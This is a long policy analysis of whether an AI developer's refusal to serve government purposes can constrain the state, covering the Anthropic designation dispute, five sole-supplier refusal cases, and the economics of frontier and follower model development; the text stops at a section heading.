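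The contradiction is real if the danger is sabotage. Someone who thinks a company may secretly poison its software should not force it to supply more, or keep the software running during a war. Yet on March 4, a day after the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic about a contract, "I think we are very close here". An agreement would have solved the problem if he feared that Anthropic would refuse some tasks. His message makes little sense if he feared sabotage, because a company willing to sabotage its software could still do so after signing.

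Hegseth told Anthropic that it could avoid designation by accepting his terms, but government lawyers later argued in Lin's court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. Lin took this argument as a concession that accepting the terms would not have been enough. She was therefore right to find the government's position inconsistent under section 3252, which requires a risk of sabotage or subversion. The inconsistency largely disappears under the D.C. Circuit's reading of FASCSA, where refusing a task can itself be the risk.

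### Limits on exports and research

A government can also restrict what a developer does for everyone else. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence to send sensitive technology abroad. The company can lose foreign customers until it gives way, although the restriction does not itself give the government the use it wants. The First Amendment limits these controls to some extent, at least when they apply to publication. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code as speech. Courts have not settled whether it also protects a model's parameters.

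Research is harder to restrict by law. The government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, which does not include a discovery that a company makes with its own money. It can impose secrecy on patent applications, but a company can avoid that by not applying for a patent.

In early December 2026, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report relayed by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public.

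Anthropic and OpenAI replied on December 5 in a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The access restriction resembles the part of the request about a small team, though the companies may have wanted it anyway, since a leak would have harmed their customers and reputations too.

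The NSA had made a similar attempt when academic cryptography was growing rapidly. In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publishing them. Asking is easier when the agency needs answers from only two companies rather than every university. But the pause would have protected secrets only if nobody else made the same discoveries. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

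The request is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's designation as a security risk. The NSA's parent department had excluded the company on that basis, yet the agency reportedly wanted to coordinate with it on some of the most sensitive research there is.

### Ownership stakes and seizure

A government can also try to influence a company by becoming a shareholder. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded the company. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It obtained more control over U.S. Steel with much less equity. As a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the firm, it received a "golden share" that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad.

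Both deals needed the company's consent, which the government got because it controlled something the company wanted. Anthropic plans a voting structure that leaves control with its founders and trustees, so buying shares on the stock market would give the government almost no power to change the company's policy. To get a golden share, the government would have to offer or withhold something that Anthropic badly needed, such as an export licence.

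A government can seize a developer without its consent, but a US president probably cannot order this alone. In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and a steel strike due to begin the next day, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and less than two months after the order, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* because neither the Constitution nor any law gave him the power. In 1947, Congress had considered allowing such seizures and decided against it. In a concurring opinion that courts still rely on, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

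The case protects companies from the president but not from Congress. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property. Congress let that power lapse in 1953 but could restore it. The Fifth Amendment would then require the government to pay a fair price for what it took, which for a leading AI company would probably be hundreds of billions of dollars.

A seized AI company would also lose its value faster than a seized steel mill would. The government could run the existing model from a copy of its parameters, but it would need the company's researchers to build the next one, and they could resign. Seizure would therefore work better for a government that needed a particular model for a year or two than for one that needed to stay at the frontier.

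### How well courts and customers protect a large developer

Anthropic's business did far better after the designations than the company had feared. More than a hundred corporate customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Yet Anthropic's annualised revenue grew almost sixfold between February and the end of October.

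The growth does not show that the designations were harmless, because revenue might have grown even faster without them. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic says they cost it billions in lost business. If the loss were $5 billion, it would be less than a third of the company's revenue from July to September. A developer with $1 billion in annual revenue could not have survived a loss of that size.

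The courts helped limit the harm to Anthropic. On March 26, Judge Lin suspended the broad bans that Trump and Hegseth had announced 27 days earlier, so customers risked losing their military contracts over dealings with Anthropic only during that time. When government lawyers argued that the company's growth proved it had suffered no stigma, she gave the figures little weight because they came from the period after her order.

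The D.C. Circuit was less protective. In April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs in wartime, MeriTalk reported. A large company may therefore find it harder to get urgent help from a court, because it can survive the loss. The September ruling could also drive away customers the designation does not legally affect. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers from Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

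Public support mostly took the form of legal briefs. Retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, while AFPI says it filed the only brief for the government. Big defence contractors and investors said almost nothing in public, according to Duffy, though trade associations supported Anthropic in court. Four senators asked both sides to keep negotiating, but only as the deadline arrived.

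Even Lin's ruling protected the company more than the limits it had set on the government. Her March order did not require the department to use Claude or prevent it from moving to other suppliers. Anthropic kept its private customers and its right to criticise the government, while the department bought models from companies that had accepted its terms.

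## What refusals by sole suppliers achieved in other industries

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is poor evidence of what a refusal can do when a government has no other supplier, because three rivals were ready to replace Claude. Five cases from other industries are better evidence, because in each case one company was the only, or nearly the only, source of something a government wanted.

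### Starlink's limits on Ukraine

Starlink, the satellite internet service owned by SpaceX, reached Ukraine in February 2022, after a cyberattack had knocked out the satellite network its military was using. Ukrainian officials later talked to other providers but acknowledged that none had Starlink's reach, according to a New York Times article carried by Deccan Herald. SpaceX supplied the first terminals free. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had no military contract when he began refusing some uses, according to Copp (2023), in *Can Elon Musk be trusted to provide Starlink internet service in combat?*

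The best-known refusal concerned a Ukrainian drone attack on the Russian fleet near Crimea in September 2022. The Ukrainians had thought that Starlink coverage extended to Crimea, and when they asked Elon Musk to enable it for the attack, he did not, according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography had said that Musk secretly ordered engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast, which stopped the attack, but Isaacson later corrected this.

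The corrected accounts still differ on whether Musk had already disabled coverage near the coast. Musk says SpaceX had not activated the area and "did not deactivate anything". The Washington Post's correction, quoted by The Daily Wire, says he had already disabled coverage within 100 kilometres of the coast. In both accounts he refused to extend the service, and nobody now says he cut it off during the attack.

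SpaceX does seem to have cut off coverage elsewhere at about the same time. According to a Reuters investigation republished by Insurance Journal (2025), Musk ordered an end to coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake, on or around September 30, 2022. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. A Ukrainian signals specialist recalled an outage of several hours, and a drone expert recalled one of several days. A Ukrainian military official said an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav failed because of the outage, although Ukraine later recaptured the town.

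Three unnamed people described the order, and SpaceX calls the report inaccurate without naming an error. The outage is better supported, because soldiers and others near the front described it separately.

SpaceX also tried to restrict a category of use. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that Starlink "was never intended to be weaponized" and that the company had worked to limit military use. Ukraine had no viable alternative at the time, according to Fortune (2023). Yet by 2025 some Ukrainian bomber and sea drones carried Starlink antennas. Either SpaceX had relaxed the limit or it could not enforce it. Ukraine got much of what it wanted without a second supplier.

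The United States responded by paying for the service, under a contract the Pentagon confirmed in June 2023, about nine months after the refusals over Crimea and Kherson (Defense News, 2023). The contract covered 400 to 500 new terminals and let the Pentagon decide where in Ukraine they would work. Ukraine had more than 42,000 terminals by then, so the Pentagon controlled coverage for only about 1 per cent of them. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine's Access to Starshield* (2024), a later contract gave another 2,500 terminals access to Starshield, the more secure military version, for a total of 3,000. That was about 6 per cent of the terminals Ukraine had received by the following April.

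The contracts gave Ukraine little security. On October 14, 2026, SpaceX slowed its military Starlink service there without warning and disrupted drone missions, a Ukrainian presidential adviser said in Xinhua's *Ukraine says SpaceX restricts military Starlink services, disrupting drone missions* (2026). Musk said that the US military, and ultimately the president, decided any such limits. But people familiar with the matter attributed the decision to Musk in CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*.

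Musk also accused Ukraine's military of breaking Starlink's terms of service by using the civilian network for drone strikes, which Ukrainian officials dispute in Scripps News' *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms of service* (2026). A breach would give the company a reason to impose limits, so the accusation fits the CBS account better than Musk's own. If CBS is right, Musk could still refuse despite the Pentagon's money, whereas if Musk is right, the power to refuse moved to Washington, which left Ukraine no safer.

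By December, Ukraine was finding ways around Starlink and its allies wanted their own systems (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026, *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*). In 2022, the European Union set aside 2.4 billion euros for satellites that would start launching in 2027 at the earliest. A government that loses Starlink may therefore have to wait at least five years for its own equivalent, whereas the Pentagon replaced Claude in seven months.

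### SpaceX's threat to retire Dragon

In June 2025, President Trump threatened to cancel Musk's federal contracts during a public quarrel. Musk answered that SpaceX would "begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft immediately", according to *Amid Trump-Musk Fight, Warren Presses Rubio on National Security Contingency Plans* (Senator Warren's office, 2025). Dragon was the only American spacecraft that could carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Warren noted in the accompanying letter that NASA was paying SpaceX about $5 billion to transport crews and supplies there.

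Musk withdrew the threat within hours. If he had carried it out, SpaceX would have lost a large contract and the government would have had a strong reason to use its legal powers to compel the company. According to Insurance Journal, the threat still worried NASA's lawyers, who felt they had to work out whether it counted as notice to end the contract.

The government then examined how much it needed SpaceX. On June 9 an official at the General Services Administration asked the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies for "scorecards" listing the value of each SpaceX contract and whether viable competitors existed, according to *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025). The government, as the buyer, was applying a rough version of the test for an irreplaceable supplier. Four people told Reuters, in an article carried by GDN Online, that the purpose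 was to prepare for possible retaliation. SpaceX had about $22 billion in federal contracts.

Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025) reports that officials found most of the SpaceX contracts essential to the Defense Department and NASA. The Daily Beast's *Donald Trump Just Can't Quit Elon Musk's SpaceX* adds that only a few might face further scrutiny. Both articles rely on the same Wall Street Journal report, which cited unnamed sources, so they do not confirm each other. The Pentagon kept buying from SpaceX and in 2026 added the company's AI models to classified networks, which is consistent with the report.

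The same administration excluded Anthropic within days of a dispute. The difference in treatment supports the view that an irreplaceable supplier is hard to punish, but SpaceX was defending its own contracts and had not prohibited the US government from doing anything.

SpaceX objected to Ukraine's use of Starlink in drone attacks, but with the Pentagon it has used its position to ask for more money. In a dispute during the Iran war, it argued that the military's LUCAS drones should be on its aviation subscription rather than a cheaper one for land or mobile use, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war*.

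### Hospira and lethal injection

Hospira was the only American maker of sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic that 34 of the 35 states with lethal injection used in executions, according to Correctional News' *Hospira Scraps Lethal Injection Drug* (2011). In 2010 the supplier of the active ingredient stopped making it, and Hospira planned to move production to its plant near Milan. The Italian government demanded proof that none of the drug would reach executioners. Hospira could not control what its wholesalers' customers did with the drug, so it discontinued it on January 21, 2011, as AP's *U.S. company discontinues key death penalty drug* (2011) reports.

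The refusal therefore came as much from Italy as from Hospira. The company said it would not risk liability in Italy, according to Scientific American's *Death-Row Drug Dilemma*. Because Hospira could not enforce a ban on one use, it stopped supplying the drug to everyone, including the hospitals it wanted to serve. An AI developer that cannot see how its customers use a model may also have to choose between supplying everyone and supplying no one.

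Hospira never resumed production of thiopental, but its withdrawal did not stop executions. A temporary shortage in 2010 had already delayed some in California and Oklahoma, so states had warning. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, Arizona and California looked for foreign suppliers, Nebraska bought thiopental from India, and Oklahoma switched to pentobarbital, which vets use to put animals down. Oklahoma first executed a prisoner with pentobarbital in December 2010, a month before Hospira's announcement.

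The companies that made the substitute drugs then also refused to supply them for executions. Lundbeck, the Danish maker of pentobarbital, restricted the drug's distribution in July 2011, and the European Union tightened export controls on execution drugs that December. By 2016, when Pfizer imposed its own restrictions after buying Hospira, every known manufacturer with federal approval for a drug used in executions had tried to block sales for that purpose. This is the closest real example of a shared norm spreading through a whole industry.

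States found ways around that as well. Texas and others turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order, and passed laws to keep their suppliers' names secret. Some states used other sedatives, such as midazolam. Alabama executed a prisoner with nitrogen gas in January 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in March 2025.

| Year | Executions in the United States |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 52 |
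| 2010 | 46 |
| 2011 | 43 |
| 2012 | 43 |
| 2013 | 39 |
| 2014 | 35 |
| 2015 | 28 |
| 2016 | 20 |

Hospira's departure in January 2011 made no obvious difference to the annual number of US executions. The larger fall came after 2012, when manufacturers were stopping prisons from getting substitute drugs, so shortages may have contributed. But executions had been falling since 1999, when there were 98, and juries were imposing fewer death sentences. In 2025 there were more than 40 executions again, about as many as before Hospira left.

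The refusals had more effect in some states, such as Ohio, which carried out its last execution in July 2018. Its governor, Mike DeWine, said he feared that drug companies would stop selling the state medicines for other patients if it used their products in executions. That threat was stronger than withholding one drug because Ohio could not replace all its medicines. An AI developer could similarly threaten to withdraw its model from all of a government's work, which Anthropic chose not to do.

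### Apple and the locked iPhone

On February 16, 2016, the US government went to court to make Apple help unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, the previous December. The FBI wanted Apple to write software that would remove the limits on guessing the phone's passcode. Apple refused, arguing that such software would endanger every iPhone user. Only Apple could produce software that the phone would accept as genuine, so Apple appeared to be the FBI's only possible supplier.

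According to the Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG, 2018), the government told the court on March 21 that an outside party had demonstrated a possible method for getting into the phone, and on March 28 that it had got in and no longer needed Apple. Apple's refusal delayed access by 41 days, counted from the first court filing. The FBI paid a firm for the method, according to the Washington Examiner's *FBI miscommunication resulted in delay in accessing San Bernardino shooters iPhone*, and Senator Dianne Feinstein later put the price at $900,000.

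Senior FBI officials had overlooked this supplier because they had not asked one of the bureau's most sophisticated technical units. The supplier, an outside firm that worked with the unit, was already about 90 per cent of the way to opening the phone in February and had a solution by March 16, according to Fortune (2018). The inspector general found no evidence that the FBI could already open the phone when its director told Congress that it could not. His statements were true, but a count of alternatives based on them would have left out a firm that was a month from succeeding.

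IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, published an argument that the FBI wanted a legal precedent against Apple more than it wanted the phone's contents. The Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter's iPhone was delayed* (2018) offers thin support for this, reporting that the head of the FBI's cryptographic unit "became frustrated that the case against Apple could no longer go forward". One manager's frustration does not establish what the FBI's leaders wanted. The outside firm helped Apple, because once the FBI could open the phone without Apple, it had no grounds for compelling the company to help.

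Apple's refusal did not keep the FBI out of the phone, but Apple never wrote the software and the court never ruled that it had to, which probably mattered more to the company. The method the FBI bought worked only on older iPhone models. The FBI found only information about work on the phone, and nothing about the plot.

### Qwest and the missing call records

Qwest, a telephone company in the western United States, had several large competitors. But only Qwest could supply its customers' complete calling records, which the NSA wanted for a national database.

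Qwest's chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, refused to give the NSA access to phone data because the agency had no warrant and he concluded that the request violated federal privacy law, according to JURIST's *Qwest cites privacy law basis for refusing NSA access to phone data* (2006). Qwest asked the NSA to go to the secret court that approves intelligence surveillance or get a letter from the attorney general's office, but the agency would do neither. Qwest's refusal left a gap in the NSA's database that included parts of 14 states, according to Truthdig.

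The gap in the NSA's call records was probably smaller than Qwest's share of customers suggests, because when a Qwest customer called someone on another network, the other company might also have had a record. Calls between two Qwest customers would have been harder for the NSA to recover.

Qwest's refusal lasted for years. The NSA kept making requests until Nacchio, the chief executive, left in June 2002, his lawyer told the AP in a story carried by the Sun Journal. His successor, Richard Notebaert, ended the talks in 2004 after the two sides could not agree, according to CBS News. The refusal is less likely to have depended on one person's preferences because it survived a change of chief executive and Qwest's lawyers had supported it from the start.

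The NSA pressed Qwest by pointing out that it was the only large carrier holding out and by appealing to its patriotism. Nacchio alleged that the government also denied Qwest contracts with the NSA and other agencies, according to ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO*. He made the allegation while fighting a conviction for insider trading and had an interest in blaming the government for Qwest's troubles. He also dated the NSA's first request to February 2001, but most press accounts say the programme began after the attacks of September 11.

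Reports that every other carrier cooperated are also uncertain. USA Today, which broke the story in May 2006, said in June that it could not confirm that Verizon and BellSouth had contracts to supply records in bulk. If either had also refused, the database would have been missing more records.

The NSA could have tried to get a court order, but that would have meant defending a secret programme before judges. From May 2006 until Congress ended the practice in 2015, the surveillance court ordered carriers to hand over call records in bulk. It is not publicly known whether Qwest received such an order, but a carrier that received one could no longer refuse on the grounds that the NSA had no court order.

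### What decided the outcomes

| Case | Suppliers | What the company refused | How long it held | How the state responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink, 2022 | One | Coverage for some Ukrainian attacks | Hours or days at Kherson; about nine months before the Pentagon contract | The US paid for control over part of the service |
| SpaceX, 2025 | One American supplier of crew flights | Threatened to retire Dragon | Hours | Reviewed the contracts and kept most of them |
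| Hospira, 2011 | One American maker | All further supply of the drug | Permanently | States changed drugs, suppliers and methods |
| Apple, 2016 | One official source, but at least one firm that could break in | Software to unlock a phone | 41 days for that phone; Apple never complied | The FBI paid the other firm |
| Qwest, from 2001 | One for each carrier's records | Records without legal authority | At least until talks ended in 2004 | The NSA applied pressure but did not go to court |

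Hospira was the only company that sold thiopental in the United States, and only Apple signed software for iPhones, but governments got around both companies by other means. Prisons needed only a drug that would kill, and the FBI needed only a way into the phone. Counting the sellers of a product therefore overstates the refuser's power when a substitute exists.

The NSA had no such substitute for Qwest's records, because it wanted facts about the particular people in them. It also had a reason to avoid court, which protected Qwest from the most obvious form of compulsion. If the NSA had been willing to seek an order in 2001, Qwest might have had to hand over the records even though no other company had them.

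A supplier of a continuing service can cut off a customer much faster than a supplier of goods can. Musk could cut Starlink service to part of a front line within hours, while prisons could keep using the drugs they already had until they expired. Claude on the Pentagon's classified systems was more like the prisons' drugs, because Anthropic could not switch it off. A model that a developer hosts itself is more like Starlink, and a sudden refusal could do real damage before a rival was ready to replace it.

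The sample is also limited to five cases that became public. If an agency quietly drops a plan because its only supplier objects, there may be no lawsuit or news story, so the sample may understate how often refusals work. It may also leave out companies that gave in without resisting.

On this evidence, a frontier developer that refuses to supply its model is more like Hospira than Qwest, because a government can usually get the same work done with something else. The developer is much more like Qwest when it refuses to hand over its users' conversations. No rival can reproduce those, so the refusal would leave a gap even in a market with dozens of competitors.

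## Projecting whether scaling costs leave fewer developers or more

A government that loses access to one model can usually do the same work with another, as long as other companies can afford to build one. Training a leading model cost about $100 million in 2023 and costs far more now. If training costs keep rising faster than sales, most developers will have to stop building leading models, and a government will find it harder to work around a refusal by any that remain. But a refusal will constrain a government for only a few months if followers can reproduce last year's capability cheaply.

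### Why one developer can be cheaper than two

Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can serve it more cheaply than several could. This often happens when a product is expensive to create but cheap to supply. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and answering a thousand questions costs $1. One developer that answers a trillion questions a year spends $2 billion, or $2 per thousand. If two developers each train a model and share the questions, they spend $3 billion, or $3 per thousand. The extra cost per question of having a second developer shrinks as the market grows. At ten trillion questions, one developer spends $1.10 per thousand and two spend $1.20.

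In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued on these grounds that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. They added that one company can build several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies can build one each, and that data, computing power and skilled researchers are all scarce. They were partly answering a leaked memo in which a Google engineer claimed the market had no significant barriers to entry. They too expected intense competition behind the frontier.

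Three years later there is still no monopoly. In mid-2023 Vipra and Korinek named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the leading developers. All three are still at the frontier and xAI has probably joined them, even though training costs have risen roughly tenfold or more. Either the tendency toward monopoly is weaker than they thought, or investors have been funding developers that could not survive on sales alone.

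### What a frontier model costs

Goldstein and Salib cite Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that the computing cost of the largest training runs was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, put the growth at between 2 and 3.5 times a year, but they rely on another 2024 study by some of the researchers behind Epoch AI's estimate. The two estimates are therefore not independent, and neither covers the models of the past two years.

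At those rates, the successor to a model that cost $100 million in March 2023 would cost between $1.3 billion and $11 billion at the end of 2026. The range is wide because small differences in growth rates compound.

Developers also have to secure data centres years ahead. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI finding that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out. Much of the computing covered by Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments will presumably serve customers rather than train models, so the commitments are partly a running cost that grows with sales.

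### How many developers the market can pay for

Goldstein and Salib answer the natural monopoly argument by arguing that a fixed cost keeps rivals out only if it is large compared with the market. In their example, a model costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run, and brings in more than $10 billion. That leaves more than $5 billion after running costs, enough to train five such models.

If G is what all customers together pay in a year, less running costs, and F is what each developer must spend to stay at the frontier, then the number of developers that can cover their costs is at most

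G / F

With G at $60 billion and F at $10 billion, the market can support six developers. If G then doubles every year while F triples, the market can support four after one year, two after two years and one after three. If both triple every year, it can still support six.

Sales have kept up with scaling costs so far. Fogelson and colleagues cite Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI's revenue had grown threefold a year since 2024, and Anthropic's annualised revenue rose almost sixfold between February and October 2026.

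However, $1 billion is too low a value for F. Goldstein and Salib concede in a footnote that frontier developers lose a lot of money, which they attribute mainly to investment in research, development and growth. A developer that stopped its research would lose its place at the frontier within months, so F should include research as well as the training run. If research brings F to $5 billion, the sales in their example support one developer rather than five.

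Low prices would not show that there are many suppliers either. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible 2045 in which fierce competition has cut profit margins to about 1 per cent, but there are only four leading companies. If all four refused a government, it would have no frontier model, however low their prices were.

### What it costs to follow

The stronger part of Goldstein and Salib's case is that a developer can stay in business a little behind the frontier at a much lower cost. Fogelson and colleagues give growth rates that make it possible to estimate how much lower. Computing power per dollar improves about 1.36-fold a year, and better algorithms and data cut the computing needed for a given result about 2.8-fold. Together they make a given capability 3.8 times cheaper each year. The leaders meanwhile triple their spending, so a follower L years behind pays this share of what a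 leader is paying now:

1 / (3 × 3.8)ᴸ

| How far behind | Share of the leader's current cost | Cost if the leader spends $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 54% | $2.7 billion |
| 6 months | 30% | $1.5 billion |
| 1 year | 9% | $440 million |
| 2 years | 0.8% | $38 million |

A company can enter on a small start-up's budget if it accepts being two years behind the leader, but it needs more than a billion dollars to be six months behind. Every figure in the last column triples a year later, because the leader is then spending $15 billion. Following therefore costs less than leading at any one time, but the cost of staying a fixed distance behind rises as fast as the cost of leading.

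Goldstein and Salib's main example of a developer catching up cheaply is DeepSeek, which trained V3 for just over $5 million, against more than $100 million for the weaker GPT-4. They say this happened a year after GPT-4's release, but it was 21 months, and in that time the cost of training a model as capable as GPT-4 should have fallen to about $10 million. DeepSeek therefore beat the trend by at least a factor of two. The $5 million excludes the research that made the training run possible, so the true saving was smaller.

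### How close recent followers have come

Open models have been catching up with closed ones faster. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divided the history of language models into three periods, timed how long open models took to match the first closed model of each, and concluded that the time has halved with each period. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, and six months to match GPT-5.2.

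Three periods are weak evidence of a trend, particularly when the researchers chose the periods themselves. The leaders had advanced further by the time a follower matched the first model of the period. The delay also looks shorter when measured from a model's release than from the end of its training. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues suppose, 114 days passed before Fable went on sale.

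The size of the gap depends on the task. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' combined tests, though they still prefer Fable for their own work. British and American government institutes found a much larger gap in hacking, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. On a harder test of 41 software flaws, the best closed models gained full control of the target for about 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 for none. The institutes tested the closed models with their safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer would see a smaller gap.

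By early December, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models, and Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind. Ergo shows that a very rich company can enter the market, but a start-up's success would be stronger evidence that barriers are falling. Ergo matters more to the Pentagon than Kimi does because the Pentagon will not use Chinese models.

Some followers save money by distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Vipra and Korinek mention an early case, Alpaca, and Cloutier and colleagues think distillation helps to explain why no leader's methods stay secret for long. A developer that refuses a government but sells to the public may therefore help train its own replacement. It can prevent this by selling its best model only to vetted customers, but it then loses some of the sales that pay for the next one. Distillation probably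 produces more followers than new leaders, since a follower needs a better model to learn from.

### Whether skill can replace money

A small developer could still reach the frontier if it knew how to get much more out of each chip. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested for such an advantage with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, using this equation:

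log-odds of a correct answer = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect captures progress that all developers share, the developer effect captures a company's own methods, and the remainder captures what is specific to one model. The estimated effect of compute, β, is 0.79, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. A model that got half the questions right would then get 69 per cent right.

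A developer's own advantage can be expressed as a multiple of compute:

M = 10^(developer effect / β)

Microsoft's effect is 1.407, so M is 10^(1.407 / 0.789), or about 61. An average small developer would have needed about 61 times Microsoft's compute to get the same score. Mertens and colleagues found the largest differences of this kind among smaller models.

At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. After correction for guessing, Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first year of the data, scored 30 per cent, and GPT-4.5, the best in the last nine months, scored 85 per cent. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute, while progress shared by all developers was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

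The developers that matter most to the Pentagon differ by much less than 61-fold. The published coefficients imply advantages over small developers of about 6 times for Google, 9 for Anthropic, 10 for OpenAI and 13 for xAI, though the last three estimates are too uncertain to rank reliably. Within a single company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. On this evidence, a company cannot stay at the frontier through cleverness alone, but it can build a cheap and useful model behind the frontier.

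Mertens and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates of compute for some closed models, but leaving those models out did not change the main result. A more important limitation is that they excluded reasoning models, which developers improve through reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text but scored 127 and 149 on capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. That 22-point gap equals about 19 months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. A new method can therefore create a large lead, but an open model matched o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in less than nine months.

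### When the gap between rich and poor developers closes

Fogelson and colleagues asked whether a developer with a fixed budget can ever catch up with one whose budget keeps growing exponentially. Better chips and algorithms help both, so the fixed-budget developer's effective compute still grows 3.8-fold a year, compared with about 11-fold for the other.

The answer depends on how one measures performance. Let P(C) be the performance of a model trained with effective compute C, and assume that more compute never makes it worse. If the rich developer's compute grows by a factor of b each year and the poor one's by a factor of a, the gap closes when

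P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0

as the number of years t increases. Fogelson and colleagues prove that this always happens if P has an upper limit, because both developers approach the same ceiling. If P has no upper limit and grows smoothly enough, the gap closes only when

P(C) / log log C → 0

The double logarithm marks the boundary because each developer's log C grows at a constant rate, so the ratio between the two developers' values settles at log b / log a. Taking the logarithm again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference. The gap between the developers therefore stays fixed on a measure that grows like log log C and widens on one that grows faster.

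Suppose a rich developer's compute grows tenfold every year and a poor developer's grows tenfold every two years. Each tenfold increase halves a model's failure rate on a fixed task and doubles the length of the longest task it can finish. Both developers start with models that succeed at the fixed task 50 per cent of the time and can finish tasks up to one hour long.

| Year | Success, rich | Success, poor | Gap | Longest task, rich | Longest task, poor | Gap |
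|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 1 hour | 1 hour | 0 hours |
| 2 | 87.5% | 75% | 12.5 points | 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 4 | 96.9% | 87.5% | 9.4 points | 16 hours | 4 hours | 12 hours |
| 8 | 99.8% | 96.9% | 2.9 points | 256 hours | 16 hours | 240 hours |

The gap between the same two developers is narrowing in how well their models do a given job but widening in the length of task those models can complete. General capability scores such as the ECI behave like task length because they rise roughly with the logarithm of compute. A follower could therefore fall further behind on the ECI every year while its model became as good as the leader's at any particular job.

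Once a model can sort drone footage, translate intercepted messages or compile profiles from purchased data with as few mistakes as an agency will tolerate, a better model adds little. Mass surveillance is largely work of this kind, so a leading developer's refusal to do it constrains a government less as other developers catch up. A better model remains useful for breaking into a well-defended network, because the defender is improving too. Autonomous weapons involve both kinds of task. Recognising a tank is a fixed task, but defeating an enemy's autonomous drones is a contest in which a small advantage may decide the result. Fogelson and colleagues make a similar point about chess, where a cheap phone can now beat any human but a stronger program still beats a weaker one.

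The gap can take a long time to close. With the growth rates and task data in the paper's published code, the gap in success rates on tasks that take a person four hours would be about 40 percentage points at the end of 2026 and about 3 at the start of 2035. Fogelson and colleagues call these estimates stylised, and they assume a follower that has never raised its budget above the cost of GPT-4. Amazon and Moonshot can presumably spend more than that. The theorem also doesn't cover contracts that go to whichever model is best, however small its lead. A government can award contracts that way while it has a choice, but if the company with the best model refuses, the government can use the next-best one.

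### Whether AI-assisted research will widen leads

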